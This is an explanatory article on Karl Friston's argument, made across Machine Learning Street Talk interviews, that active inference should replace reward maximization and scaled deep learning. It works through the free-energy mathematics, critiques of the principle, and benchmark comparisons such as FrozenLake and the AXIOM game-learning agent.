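# Karl Friston's case for active inference against reward maximization and deep learning on Machine Learning Street Talk

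## The interviews and the theory Friston defends

Karl Friston is a British neuroscientist at University College London who made his name with a technique for analysing brain activity. The academic search engine Semantic Scholar ranked him the most influential neuroscientist in 2016, according to the notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's *#033 Prof. Karl Friston* (2020). He also originated the free-energy principle, the claim that one can describe anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings as if it were inferring the causes of what it senses. Friston and his collaborators have used that principle to build active inference, a theory of behaviour in which perception and action both reduce a quantity called free energy.

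They conclude from it that intelligence comes from agents that reduce uncertainty about their world, and that artificial intelligence research has instead put its effort into agents that maximize reward and into ever larger neural networks. Friston has made this case repeatedly on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. Several of the people who joined him in making the case worked for VERSES AI, a Los Angeles company that has since closed its AI work.

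### The interviews

Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) is a long-form technical podcast about AI. Tim Scarfe and Keith Duggar ran it together in its early years. By November 2026 it had reached 273 episodes, and MLST at that time listed Scarfe as running it and Duggar as a regular participant.

Friston's first episode came out on 13 December 2020 and runs to almost three hours. The AI researcher Connor Leahy joined Scarfe and Duggar as an interviewer, and the topics included whether prediction is enough for intelligence. Friston returned on 2 March 2022 for *#67 Prof. KARL FRISTON 2.0* (Machine Learning Street Talk, 2022), to discuss emergence, consciousness and the mathematics of boundaries. The 11 March 2023 episode, *#106* (Machine Learning Street Talk, 2023), covered collective intelligence, ChatGPT and ethics. Its theme was based on an early version of the white paper *Designing Ecosystems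 of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2024).

Friston appeared on Machine Learning Street Talk with Christopher Buckley and Maxwell Ramstead in *Autopoitic Enactivism and the Free Energy Principle* (5 September 2023). The three answered critics from enactivism, a school that explains cognition through the activity of a living body and rejects the view of the mind as an information processor. Friston returned with Riddhi Pitliya for *DOES AI HAVE AGENCY?* (7 January 2024). The episode *Karl Friston* (10 September 2025) covered consciousness and whether intelligence can exist only in a middle range of physical sizes. The podcast's episode list also includes a conversation between Friston and the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram.

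Machine Learning Street Talk also interviewed Friston's colleagues. Duggar spoke with Ramstead in *Dr. MAXWELL RAMSTEAD* (16 July 2023). *Dr. Thomas Parr* (1 May 2024) covers the textbook *Active Inference*, which Parr wrote with Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston. Sanjeev Namjoshi, who had just finished a more engineering-focused book on the subject, appeared in *Dr. Sanjeev Namjoshi* (22 October 2024). The computational neuroscientist Jeff Beck, who had appeared in an earlier episode on the Bayesian brain, returned for *Bayesian Brain, Scientific Method, and Models* (31 December 2025) and *VAEs Are Energy-Based Models?* (25 January 2026).

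In 2020 the podcast introduced Friston only as a University College London academic. VERSES's *Autopoietic Enactivism and the Free Energy Principle* (2024) gives company titles for all three guests on the September 2023 episode. It lists Friston as chief scientist, Ramstead as research and development director, and Buckley, also a professor at Sussex University, as machine-learning lead. Ramstead was already the company's director of research when Duggar interviewed him that July. Pitliya was a doctoral student at Oxford who worked with Friston at VERSES. Ron Green introduced Namjoshi as a machine learning engineer at VERSES in an undated podcast, *How Active Inference is Bridging Neuroscience and AI with Dr. Sanjeev Namjoshi*.

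Parr's known post was academic. UX Magazine's *How do human brains inform “thinking” machines* describes him as a clinical fellow in neurology at Oxford, and *Five Fristonian Formulae*, an editorial by Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025), lists him in the same department. Beck's employer at the time of his interviews is unconfirmed, so his views should not count as the company's.

Five guests came from the same company, so their agreement should count more like one opinion than five independent ones. Friston told an interviewer in VERSES's *Karl's Corner* (2025) that "all my students grew up and left me", most of them for jobs at VERSES. Ramstead had done part of his doctoral research under Friston's supervision. The hosts were sympathetic too, and Machine Learning Street Talk's notes to the 2025 episode describe Friston as their "hero". None of this makes the arguments wrong.

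### The free-energy principle

Friston likes to introduce his theory to newcomers in one of two ways, which he called the low road and the high road on another podcast, Singularity's *How Free Energy Shapes the Future of AI*. The low road starts from the brain, which guesses what is out there, predicts the sensory input it should receive if the guess is right, subtracts that prediction from the actual input, and uses the error to correct the guess. On the high road, he starts from physics and looks for the laws of motion that any self-organizing thing must follow if it persists.

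On the low road the central object is a generative model, a probability model of how hidden states of the world produce observations. Write $s$ for the hidden states and $o$ for an observation. The model is then a joint distribution:

$$p(o,s) = p(o\mid s)\,p(s)$$

Here $p(s)$ is the prior, the probability of each state before any evidence comes in, and $p(o\mid s)$ is the probability of each observation given that state. The surprise of an observation, $-\ln p(o)$, is large when the model makes the observation improbable. This is a term from information theory and need not correspond to the feeling of surprise. Computing it exactly means adding up the contributions of every hidden state that could have produced the observation, which is usually infeasible for a complex world.

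The high road requires a boundary between a thing and everything else. This boundary is the Markov blanket, the set of states through which all influence between a system's inside and outside must pass. In probabilistic terms, once the state of the blanket is known, the inside carries no further information about the outside. Friston and colleagues give the example of air temperature, which acts directly on the skin but not on the internal organs. The blanket consists of sensory states, which carry influence inward, and active states, which carry it outward. It can coincide with a physical membrane but doesn't have to.

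Namjoshi gave Machine Learning Street Talk the example of four compounds that turn into one another in a loop, inside a wall that they help to build. When the wall starts to break down, raw materials leak in and the reactions repair it. Ordinary chemistry can explain how this arrangement arises without the free-energy principle. The principle takes the boundary as given and describes what the system must be doing while the boundary lasts.

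A system that goes on existing as the same kind of thing must keep returning to the same small set of states. Human bodies, for instance, survive only within a narrow range of temperatures, so living humans are nearly always inside it. Under a model that fits this kind of body, sensations typical of that range are probable and sensations from outside it are surprising. Continuing to exist as that kind of thing therefore amounts to keeping surprise low over time.

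Namjoshi conceded that there is "a bit of a" tautology in this, since anything that failed to keep its surprise low would no longer be there to study. Friston accepted something similar in The Montreal Review's *If I Exist I Have Adapted*, where he said that the free-energy principle is not a theory. He classes it with Hamilton's principle of least action in physics, as a method for describing how certain things behave. This matters for the argument about AI because experiments can test a particular brain model or program built with the method, but cannot test the method itself in the same way. The method's generality is also no evidence that programs built with it will work well.

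### Variational free energy

Since an agent cannot usually compute surprise, it needs a substitute that it can compute. Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprise. Let $q(s)$ be the agent's current belief about the hidden states. Then

$$F = \mathrm{KL}[q(s)\,\|\,p(s)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(o\mid s)]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two are identical. The first term is the complexity of the belief, or how far the agent has moved from its prior. The expectation in the second term is accuracy, or how well the belief accounts for the observation on average. Free energy is complexity minus accuracy, and the agent already has everything in the formula.

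A little algebra shows why this is a bound on surprise. The same quantity can take the form

$$F = \mathrm{KL}[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)] - \ln p(o)$$

where $p(s\mid o)$ is the ideal belief, the one that Bayes' rule would give after the observation. Because the divergence cannot fall below zero, $F$ cannot fall below the surprise, and it equals the surprise exactly when the agent's belief is the ideal one. An agent that adjusts its belief to lower $F$ is therefore approximating Bayesian inference, whether or not it ever applies Bayes' rule.

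Deep learning shares this part of the theory, and the disagreement begins with the theory's account of action. Machine learning researchers call $-F$ the evidence lower bound and train some kinds of generative neural network by maximizing it, a connection Friston himself pointed out to Singularity.

### Active inference in a warm room

Namjoshi also uses body temperature to explain the role of action, which I illustrate here with invented numbers. Suppose a woman sitting indoors has a model with two hidden states, a comfortable room (prior probability 0.9) and an overheated one (0.1). The probability that she sweats is 0.1 in a comfortable room and 0.8 in an overheated one. She starts to sweat. Under her model, that observation had a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17, so its surprise is $-\ln 0.17$, about 1.77.

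If she keeps her prior belief, complexity is zero, but the belief explains the sweat badly and free energy is 2.09. Perception means revising the belief. Bayes' rule raises the probability of an overheated room from 0.1 to 0.47. This adds 0.45 in complexity but reduces inaccuracy from 2.09 to 1.32, so free energy falls to 1.77. Free energy now equals surprise, and revising the belief further cannot lower it.

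She can reduce her surprise by opening a window. Her skin then dries, and dry skin has a probability of 0.83 under the same model, which is a surprise of only 0.19. Perception had already fitted her beliefs to her observations, and opening the window changed those observations to ones her model makes probable.

In active inference, the prior encodes both what an agent expects and what it seeks. Because her body "expects" to be at a comfortable temperature, a person in a hot room acts until it is, rather than settling into the belief that she lives in a hot room. A distribution over outcomes that encodes what the agent seeks is called its prior preferences. Friston and colleagues describe learning in the same terms, as a slower adjustment of the model's parameters, and conclude that the evidence for the model is the only thing an agent needs to optimize. To choose among plans, the agent ranks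 them by a related score, expected free energy, which combines preferred outcomes with expected information gain.

They also apply the description very widely, "from rocks to rockstars". If a rock, too, gathers evidence for its own existence, the description alone does not separate intelligent things from the rest, and it gives an engineer little guidance about which machine to build. Some critics doubt that it captures even living things, including Kathryn Nave in a 2025 book introduced in New Books Network's *Kathryn Nave, "A Drive to Survive"*. The case for active inference as a way of making AI therefore has to rest on its more specific claims against two rival approaches.

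### The two rivals

Reward maximization is the idea behind reinforcement learning. At each step $t$ the agent takes an action and receives a number, the reward $r_t$: a chess program, say, might get 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. The agent's task is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible. Usually the sum is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

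where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Many methods work by learning a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from each state. Nothing in this definition mentions beliefs. An agent may form them, and often it must in order to do well, but the quantity it maximizes is reward.

In an abstract for the University of Waterloo's *DLS* lecture series, Friston compared this account of choice with the account of perception as belief optimization and asked whether a single imperative could underlie both. His answer is maximizing model evidence. An agent that gathers evidence for its model seeks the outcomes it prefers, because the model assigns them high probability. It also seeks information, because it cannot secure those outcomes while it is unsure about the state of the world. Reward is then one component among others, the log-probability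 of a preferred outcome, and curiosity follows from the theory without a separate bonus.

Agents in the white paper still optimize, and they still have goals, which they hold as probabilities. The podcast's notes to the 2020 episode therefore overstate the contrast when they describe a move away from "goal-directed optimisation".

Scaled deep learning is the second rival. A neural network is a large function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and training changes them gradually to reduce the network's errors on a body of data. A large language model, for example, learns to predict the next piece of a text. Scaling means improving such networks by using more data, computing power and parameters, and it has been central to the progress of language models. The two rivals are compatible, and developers commonly train a language model on text and then improve it with reinforcement learning.

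Friston told Singularity that measuring progress in data and parameters is "exactly the wrong direction from the point of view of the physicist". He argued that a good system finds the least data that will resolve its uncertainty, and runs efficiently. He and his colleagues want AI to grow not merely by adding layers to one network but by joining many small, specialized intelligences that share beliefs, much as cells make up organisms. Beck holds a related view. In the notes to his December 2025 interview, Machine Learning Street Talk compares the systems he has in mind to video game engines, with thousands of small models of objects that engineers can swap and update separately.

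Friston bases his argument for energy efficiency on the complexity term. Changing a belief takes physical work, he says, citing Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum for the energy needed to erase information. A system that minimizes free energy keeps complexity low, so it should also use little energy. But complexity in the formula measures how far beliefs move from the prior, not the number of parameters, the size of the training set, or the electricity a data centre uses. A very large network could in principle make smaller and more efficient updates than a small one. To draw conclusions about large models from the formula, Friston needs evidence about how real systems behave.

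He also criticizes language models for a reason unrelated to their size. In his August 2025 interview with VERSES, he said that an efficient system must be able to "quantify, represent, encode, and store your uncertainty", because a system can seek missing information only if it can identify what is missing. He added that language models lack agency, since they do not choose what data to gather next.

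## What the mathematics shows about free energy and reward

An active inference agent and a reward maximizer can hold the same beliefs about the world and still act differently, because they score plans differently. The active inference agent computes each plan's expected free energy, $G$, and favours the plan with the lowest score:

$$G = -\mathbb{E}[\ln P(o)] - \text{expected information gain}$$

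$P(o)$ represents the agent's prior preferences, and the expectation is over the outcomes the agent predicts under the plan. The first term is small when the plan will probably lead to preferred outcomes. It works like negative expected reward, where the reward for an outcome is $\ln P(o)$.

The second term measures how much the agent expects to learn. For each observation it might make, the agent computes the KL divergence between its belief about the hidden states after the observation and its current belief, then averages over the observations. The result is zero if no possible observation would change the agent's beliefs. Because the term has a minus sign, a more informative plan gets a better score.

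### Two levers

Suppose a known lever pays a coin 60% of the time. A new lever either always pays or never pays, with equal probability. The agent's preferences are 0.8 for a coin and 0.2 for no coin.

| Lever | $-\mathbb{E}[\ln P(o)]$ | Information gain | $G$ | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.6 |
| New | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.5 |

One pull of the new lever reveals which kind it is. The active inference agent values that information at $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so it tries the new lever. A reward maximizer with a single pull chooses the known lever, because it pays 0.6 coins on average and the new one pays 0.5.

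With two pulls, the reward maximizer also starts with the new lever. Half the time the lever pays, and the agent pulls it again for two coins in total. Otherwise the agent switches to the known lever and expects 0.6 coins. This strategy averages 1.3 coins, against 1.2 for pulling the known lever twice.

So a reward maximizer can be curious without a curiosity bonus if it plans far enough ahead to use what it learns. This weakens Friston's claim to an advantage here. When there is only one pull, his agent also gives up a tenth of a coin, on average, for knowledge it can never use.

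But the reward maximizer had to work out what it would do after each possible result. That is easy with two levers and two pulls, but it quickly becomes infeasible as the number of steps grows. Adding a term that assigns immediate value to information can substitute for the longer calculation and takes less computation. Reinforcement learning researchers have also proposed such terms, usually as additions to an existing objective.

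The agent's choice depends on the numbers 0.8 and 0.2 as much as on the formula. A third lever that was certain to pay would have a $G$ of $-\ln 0.8$, the same as the new lever, so with these preferences the agent is indifferent between a guaranteed coin and a lever that pays half the time. If it preferred coins any less strongly, it would reject the guaranteed coin. If it preferred coins to blanks by more than 1,024 to 1, it would choose the known lever over the new one.

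A defender could fairly reply that 0.8 describes an agent that doesn't care much about coins. But somebody still has to choose the number, as with a reward function.

### When the two theories choose the same action

In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020), Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, including Friston and Parr, proved under what conditions an active inference agent will act as a perfect reward maximizer would. A perfect reward maximizer is Bellman optimal, meaning that no other rule for choosing actions gives more expected reward, from any state at any time. One way to find such a rule is backward induction, which solves the last decision first and then works back, assuming at each step that the agent will make the best choices later.

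The proof turns rewards into preferences with the formula $C_\beta(s) \propto \exp(\beta R(s))$, where $R(s)$ is the reward in state $s$ and $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent prefers states with higher reward. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the agent comes to prefer only the states with the highest reward. The proof also assumes that the agent knows the reward function, knows how likely each action is to lead to each state, and infers the current state exactly.

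Under those assumptions, the standard form of active inference is Bellman optimal only when the agent plans one step ahead. A later form, sophisticated inference, is Bellman optimal over any finite number of steps. If several courses of action tie for the highest reward, the agent favors those that keep its options open and yield informative observations.

The lever example shows that the standard form fails at two steps because it scores fixed sequences of actions. If the preference for coins is so sharp that the information term no longer matters, the expected return is 1.2 coins for pulling the known lever twice, 1.1 for pulling each lever once, and 1.0 for pulling the new lever twice, so the agent starts with the known lever. The best rule is to pull the new lever first, then stay with it if it pays and switch if it doesn't. No fixed sequence can express that rule. Sophisticated inference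 finds it by scoring each action assuming that the agent will choose the next one based on what has happened.

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) measured this weakness in a small simulated maze. A cue in the maze shows which of two goals is rewarded, and moves can drop the agent into a safe spot with a lower reward. Over 200 episodes, the standard planner reached the right goal 61% of the time and sophisticated inference 94%. The standard planner often skipped the cue because its plans could not account for how it would react to the cue.

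The theorem shows that reward maximization is a limiting case of active inference. It does not show that active inference is the better method, because the two agents earn the same reward in that limit. It also assumes a known world and exact inference, which leaves out most of what makes reinforcement learning hard. Da Costa and colleagues note that sophisticated inference generally doesn't infer states exactly in practice.

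The best-known argument for reward maximization is a conjecture without a mathematical proof. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximize reward. A squirrel that minimizes hunger needs perception to find good nuts, memory to recover them and some social skill to protect them from thieves. They argue that in a rich enough environment, an agent that learns to maximize one simple reward would acquire such abilities in the process.

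Silver and colleagues treat information the same way. Turning one's head to check for a predator takes energy and time, so a reward maximizer should look when looking is worth the effort. This is the two-pull argument on a larger scale. But they offer no theoretical guarantee about how much experience a learning agent would need, so Friston could still be right that an agent built to seek information would learn from less data.

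They also distinguish their hypothesis from the trivial one that a designer can produce almost any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour. The interesting claim is that simple rewards are enough. Active inference needs the same distinction, since a designer can also write the desired behaviour into the prior preferences. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) objected to compressing everything an agent should care about into a single number. Expected free energy is also a single number, so their objection does not favour Friston's approach over reward maximization.

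### Where the information term comes from

Friston's case would be stronger if curiosity followed from the free-energy principle instead of having to be added to it. The usual argument is that an agent exists by minimizing free energy, so it can only consistently believe that its future actions will minimize free energy too. Since it has not yet made its future observations, on this argument it must minimize the free energy it expects.

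Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, accepted the starting point and checked the last step. Buckley later appeared with Friston on Machine Learning Street Talk, so this criticism came from inside the research programme. The three researchers applied the formula for variational free energy to a future moment under a given plan, averaged over the observations the agent predicts, and called the result the free energy of the future.

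It discourages exploration, because the complexity term becomes a penalty on expected information gain. To get from there to $G$, one has to subtract the information gain:

$$G = \text{free energy of the future} - \text{expected information gain}$$

The free energy of the future is 0.78 for the known lever and 0.92 for the new one, so an agent that minimized it would pull the known lever. Millidge and colleagues concluded that the information term in $G$ is "present by construction". They also showed that $G$ usually lies below the expected surprise, whereas variational free energy lies above the surprise. Lowering $G$ therefore doesn't guarantee lower surprise.

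They proposed a replacement that minimizes the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it desires. This score contains the same information term and becomes ordinary variational free energy once an observation arrives. It gives a principled route to curiosity, but it assumes that agents should bring the predicted future into line with the desired one.

Later work has made the addition more explicit. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) obtains planning by giving the agent a prior over paths that favours low expected free energy ($G$). The paper also links $G$ to Bayesian decision theory and the theory of optimal experiments. Both links are good reasons to use $G$, but neither depends on the free-energy principle.

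Nuijten and colleagues derived planning with $G$ from minimizing variational free energy, plus a penalty for changing beliefs. To do this, they added "epistemic priors" to the agent's model, which are extra factors that make informative plans more probable. They say they constructed these priors to make the derivation work.

Their experiment tested the effect of the epistemic priors in a T-shaped maze, where one arm holds a reward and a cue off the direct route reveals which arm. With the priors, the agent visited the cue and found the reward in all 200 episodes. Two versions without them never visited the cue and found the reward in 48% and 52% of episodes, no better than guessing.

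These failures don't count against reward maximization in general, because a reward maximizer that planned over its own future beliefs would also visit the cue. The detour raises its expected reward from 0 to 1. In a third environment, where the agent had to find a key and open a door, a version that already planned properly succeeded 89% of the time with or without the epistemic priors. The agent came across the key and the door just by moving around.

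*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the approach to agents that must learn how their world works, by adding epistemic priors for that kind of learning. Proper planning requires a further correction. On the current mathematics, then, the information term is compatible with the free-energy principle but does not follow from it without further assumptions. Designers of active inference agents add curiosity, much as reinforcement learning researchers add an exploration bonus.

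### An alpha to tip the scales

The hosts of Machine Learning Street Talk also questioned the principle itself. In the 2020 interview, one discussion concerned "an alpha to tip the scales", and the chapter heading in Machine Learning Street Talk's notes answers with both an emphatic no and an emphatic yes. The notes do not define the alpha. The preceding chapter is about minimizing complexity, so it was probably a weight on complexity relative to accuracy:

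$$F_\alpha = \alpha \times \text{complexity} - \text{accuracy}$$

On that reading, both answers are defensible. Only $\alpha = 1$ gives variational free energy and agrees with Bayes' rule. With $\alpha = 2$, the evidence would count for less, so the woman who starts to sweat indoors would put the probability of an overheated room at 0.24 instead of 0.47.

A modeller can keep $\alpha$ at 1 and get much the same effect by building a model in which sweating is weaker evidence of heat. The principle specifies how an agent should weigh evidence under a given model but not which model to use, and choosing the model is a large part of building an AI system.

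### Fuzzy boundaries

The hosts brought up the issue of fuzzy Markov blankets in 2020 and again in 2022. Real boundaries let material through, as when cells swap molecules with their surroundings or a whirlpool keeps its shape while all of its water is replaced.

The 2022 discussion then turned to whether reality is densely or sparsely coupled. In a sparsely coupled system, each part interacts directly with only a few others, but this does not guarantee that the system contains Markov blankets. Suppose the inside and outside of a system never interact directly, but the boundary affected both an hour ago. Both may still carry traces of the boundary's earlier state, so they can remain correlated even when its present state is known, which a Markov blanket does not allow.

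Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley examined the problem in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), using some of the simplest systems to which the principle might apply. They found that the blankets it requires appear only under narrow conditions. They also objected to a step that equates the average of a system's motion with the motion of its average state, because the two are not always equal.

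Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, replied that these results are accurate but do not undermine the principle. They argued that the critics had found a real ambiguity in earlier papers but had misread how surprise relates to variational free energy. A second reply, *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022), worked out when sparse coupling produces a blanket in systems whose long-run states follow a bell curve. Its acknowledgements thank Aguilera for catching an error in an earlier draft.

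Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai had already criticized the derivation in *A technical critique of some parts of the free energy principle* (2021). They showed that different papers had used non-equivalent definitions of a Markov blanket, and gave counterexamples to the original proof that a system's internal states behave as if performing inference. Friston, Da Costa and Parr answered that the critique addressed an early formulation, and set out the assumptions about coupling that the argument needs.

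In both exchanges, the defenders kept the principle by specifying more exactly where it applies. This is normal in mathematics, but it weakens the claim that the principle covers everything that persists, because someone now has to check whether each kind of system meets the conditions.

Philosophers separately object that treating a Markov blanket as the real edge of an organism assumes that the structure of a statistical model matches the world's. In statistics, a Markov blanket is the set of variables in a model that makes all the others irrelevant for predicting a given one, and it can change when the modeller chooses different variables.

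These criticisms cast doubt on the argument that physics requires intelligent systems to work by active inference. They matter less for active inference as software. An engineer decides what a program's inputs and outputs are, so its boundary is clear from the start, and the formulas for $F$ and $G$ work whether or not a whirlpool has a Markov blanket.

### From a principle to a design

Ramstead makes the broadest version of that argument. According to excerpts from his Machine Learning Street Talk interview, posted on the forum LessWrong as *The Physics of Survival*, he regards the free-energy principle as extending the second law of thermodynamics to open systems. On this view, anything that survives must obey the principle.

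If that is right, the principle gives no reason to prefer active inference to its rivals. A robot trained to maximize reward and a data centre running a language model also persist, so each would satisfy the principle as fully as an agent that computes $G$. Physicists can use the second law to compare engines, but only by calculating how close each comes to a limit on efficiency. Friston would need a comparable calculation for AI systems, and his argument from the complexity term does not include one.

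The free energy principle also does not explain how the systems it describes arise, a point covered in the 2020 interview. This gap is more serious for engineering than for biology, because someone who wants to build an intelligent machine has to find an intelligent system among all those that could persist, and the principle gives no method for finding one.

The recommendations that would help such a person are narrower: giving the agent an explicit model of its world, tracking its uncertainty, and counting information when it scores a plan. An engineer can follow all this advice while rejecting the free-energy principle, or accept the principle and still train a large network on reward. The case for the advice depends on whether agents built that way learn faster or perform better than the alternatives.

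## How active inference has performed against deep learning

Friston's most testable claim is that small agents that gather the observations they need can replace systems that process huge fixed datasets. He made this argument in March 2023, according to a machine-generated summary of the Machine Learning Street Talk episode. If he is right, an agent that chooses its own data should learn a task from fewer observations than a neural network needs.

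According to the same summary, Friston argues that generative AI produces content and not beliefs. *Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, 2024), which Friston co-wrote, draws a similar contrast. Living things use their models to control actions that keep them alive, which ties those models to the body and the world, while generative AI systems learn passive models. Friston's claim is harder to test, because a system's output doesn't show directly whether there is a belief behind it. Still, a system that represents what it doesn't know should behave differently at the limits of its knowledge, either by declining to answer or by looking for more information.

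Beck added a third complaint in January 2026. Continual learning, he said, is among the "most critical missing elements right now", according to Machine Learning Street Talk's transcript. He wants a system that notices when something surprises it, starts learning, and adds a new piece to its model. His example is a robot that meets a beach ball for the first time. If the robot just stops, it is no use to anyone. It should poke the ball, as a child would, and learn from how the ball moves. (Beck would try this in simulation first, in case the most informative experiment turned out to be kicking the ball as hard as possible.)

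He did not claim that neural networks can never do this. He called test-time training, which adjusts some of a network's weights when a new input arrives, a "great trick". He objected that developers usually train the network without it and switch it on only at deployment, though he added that he was no expert on the subject.

### Nine squares of ice

Sajid, Ball and colleagues, including Friston and Parr, ran an early direct comparison in *Active inference* (2019). They used a simplified version of FrozenLake, a standard test for reinforcement learning, in which an agent crosses a 3 × 3 grid to fetch a frisbee without falling into a hole. The frisbee and the hole occupy two known squares, but the active inference agent does not initially know which is in which. Reaching the frisbee scores 100.

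One comparison agent used Q-learning, which learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each move in each square. The other used Bayesian reinforcement learning, which keeps probabilities for how the lake works and where the reward is. Every agent played 500 episodes, and the researchers repeated the run 200 times. The frisbee stayed in place in one version of the task and swapped places with the hole five times in the other.

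| Agent | Average score, frisbee stays | Average score, frisbee moves |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random moves | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Q-learning, random moves phased out | 80.4 | 65.1 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Active inference, no preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

Active inference and Bayesian reinforcement learning did equally well when the frisbee stayed put, but active inference did much better when the frisbee moved. Its score of 98.9 matches the expected score of an agent that guesses in the first episode and then fails exactly once each time the frisbee moves, an average of 5.5 failures in 500 episodes. An agent could hardly do better, since nothing warns it that the frisbee has moved.

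But the active inference agent's designers had given its model a hidden variable with two values, one for each arrangement of the lake, so a single fall into the hole was enough for the agent to infer that the lake had switched. The Bayesian agent had no such variable. It needed enough new evidence to outweigh all it had accumulated for the old location, and this took longer with each swap. Sajid and colleagues acknowledged that with additional design choices it might have matched active inference. So the experiment shows the value of a correct model of how the world can change, and a reward maximizer could use the same model.

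Curiosity alone was not enough for the agent without preferences. It fell into the hole half the time, because it learned as much about the lake from falling in as from finding the frisbee.

### AXIOM and the ten games

Active inference researchers have usually built a new model for each task, which is a serious handicap against neural networks that learn many tasks with the same design. A team led from VERSES tried to overcome this with a program that learns simple video games from the pixels on the screen, without a neural network (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025, *AXIOM*).

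AXIOM first sorts the pixels of each frame into objects. It treats each object as a blob with a position, a colour and a size, and assigns each pixel to the blob it fits best. It then groups the objects into types by colour and shape, so that what it learns about one ball applies to the next. To predict movement, it keeps a library of simple motions, such as falling or sliding, which all objects share. Each motion is a linear rule for where an object will be in the next frame. Finally, AXIOM learns to predict when an object will switch motions and what reward will follow, using the player's action and the type and distance of the nearest other object.

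The program builds each of these parts out of clusters, and it adds clusters as it plays. When an observation $y$ arrives, AXIOM scores how well each existing cluster $c$ predicts it. It starts a new cluster if even the best score is too low:

$$\max_c \mathbb{E}[\log p(y\mid\Theta_c)] < \log p_0(y) + \log \alpha$$

Here $\Theta_c$ denotes the parameters of cluster $c$, $p_0(y)$ is the probability of the observation under an empty cluster, and a larger $\alpha$ makes the program more likely to add clusters, up to a fixed maximum. Every 500 frames, AXIOM also tries merging pairs of the clusters that predict interactions and rewards. Suppose the player has missed a ball at several points along the bottom of the screen and lost reward each time. Merging those events gives a general rule that a ball reaching the bottom edge loses reward, even in places where none has landed yet.

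This is close to what Beck asked for, and Heins and colleagues thank him for discussions about the design. AXIOM simulates up to 512 possible futures and picks the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy.

The team also built the test, Gameworld 10K, which has ten games and gives an agent 10,000 steps to learn each one. The comparison systems were BBF and DreamerV3, two deep reinforcement learning systems known for learning from little data. BBF learns directly which actions lead to reward, while DreamerV3 learns a neural model of the world and uses it to improve its play. The table shows the total reward over the 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs.

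| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

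The full version of AXIOM beat both neural networks in six games and tied with the better one in two. It did worse than both in Cross and Drive by Heins and colleagues' own averages, although they write that it did at least as well as both in every game. Its biggest wins were in Gold and Hunt, where the networks had learned very little by the end. In games where the networks seemed to do no better than chance, they improved with more training, so AXIOM's advantage is that it learns faster, as Friston predicted.

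The results give less support to Friston's explanation for it. When the team removed the information gain term, the average score rose in eight of the ten games, and this version beat both neural networks in nine. Most of the changes are small compared with the variation between runs, but those in Cross and Drive are not. The term did help in Bounce, although Heins and colleagues explain that it sometimes drew the agent towards situations that were informative but punishing.

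An agent that scores plans only by predicted reward is close to an ordinary reward maximizer with a good model. AXIOM's success therefore seems to come mostly from how it represents objects rather than from the curiosity that sets active inference apart. How much curiosity helps may depend on the game. Sajid and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in the shooting game Doom in which active inference agents did better than versions without the information term.

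### What the designers built in

AXIOM has built-in assumptions that a screen contains objects, that objects move in simple segments, and that they interact mainly with whatever is nearest. The team that built it then designed games with single-colour shapes, continuous movement and few interactions. A program with these assumptions ought to do well on such games, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle a cluttered photograph or a page of text.

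In one variant, the researchers tuned AXIOM further by hand, setting the distance at which objects interact for each game so that AXIOM didn't have to learn it. The average score rose in nine games, including Explode, where it went from 180 to 234. AXIOM received full frames of 210 × 160 pixels, while the networks received frames shrunk to 84 × 84 or 96 × 96, in line with their published designs.

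Heins and colleagues list the hand-built assumptions as the main limitation and leave Atari games and Minecraft for future work. They also reasonably argue that people don't learn games from nothing either, and that infants already seem to expect objects to move smoothly. But this argument supports giving machines some knowledge about objects, which other researchers have done with neural networks.

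The test of continual learning was small but encouraging. Halfway through a run of Explode, the researchers changed the colour or shape of every object. AXIOM coped with new shapes because it still recognized the objects. With new colours, it created new object types, lost some reward while it relearned how they behaved, and then recovered. The researchers could prevent most of this loss by telling it in advance to identify objects by shape alone.

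AXIOM's efficiency results are mixed. It used between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, against 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating its model took 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. But AXIOM also spent 252 to 534 milliseconds per step on planning, which BBF doesn't do. Counting both updating and planning, AXIOM was two to four times slower than BBF and two to four times faster than DreamerV3 on the same kind of chip. Friston's argument about energy moves too quickly from simple models to low computation, since an agent can use the computation it saves with a simpler model to simulate possible futures.

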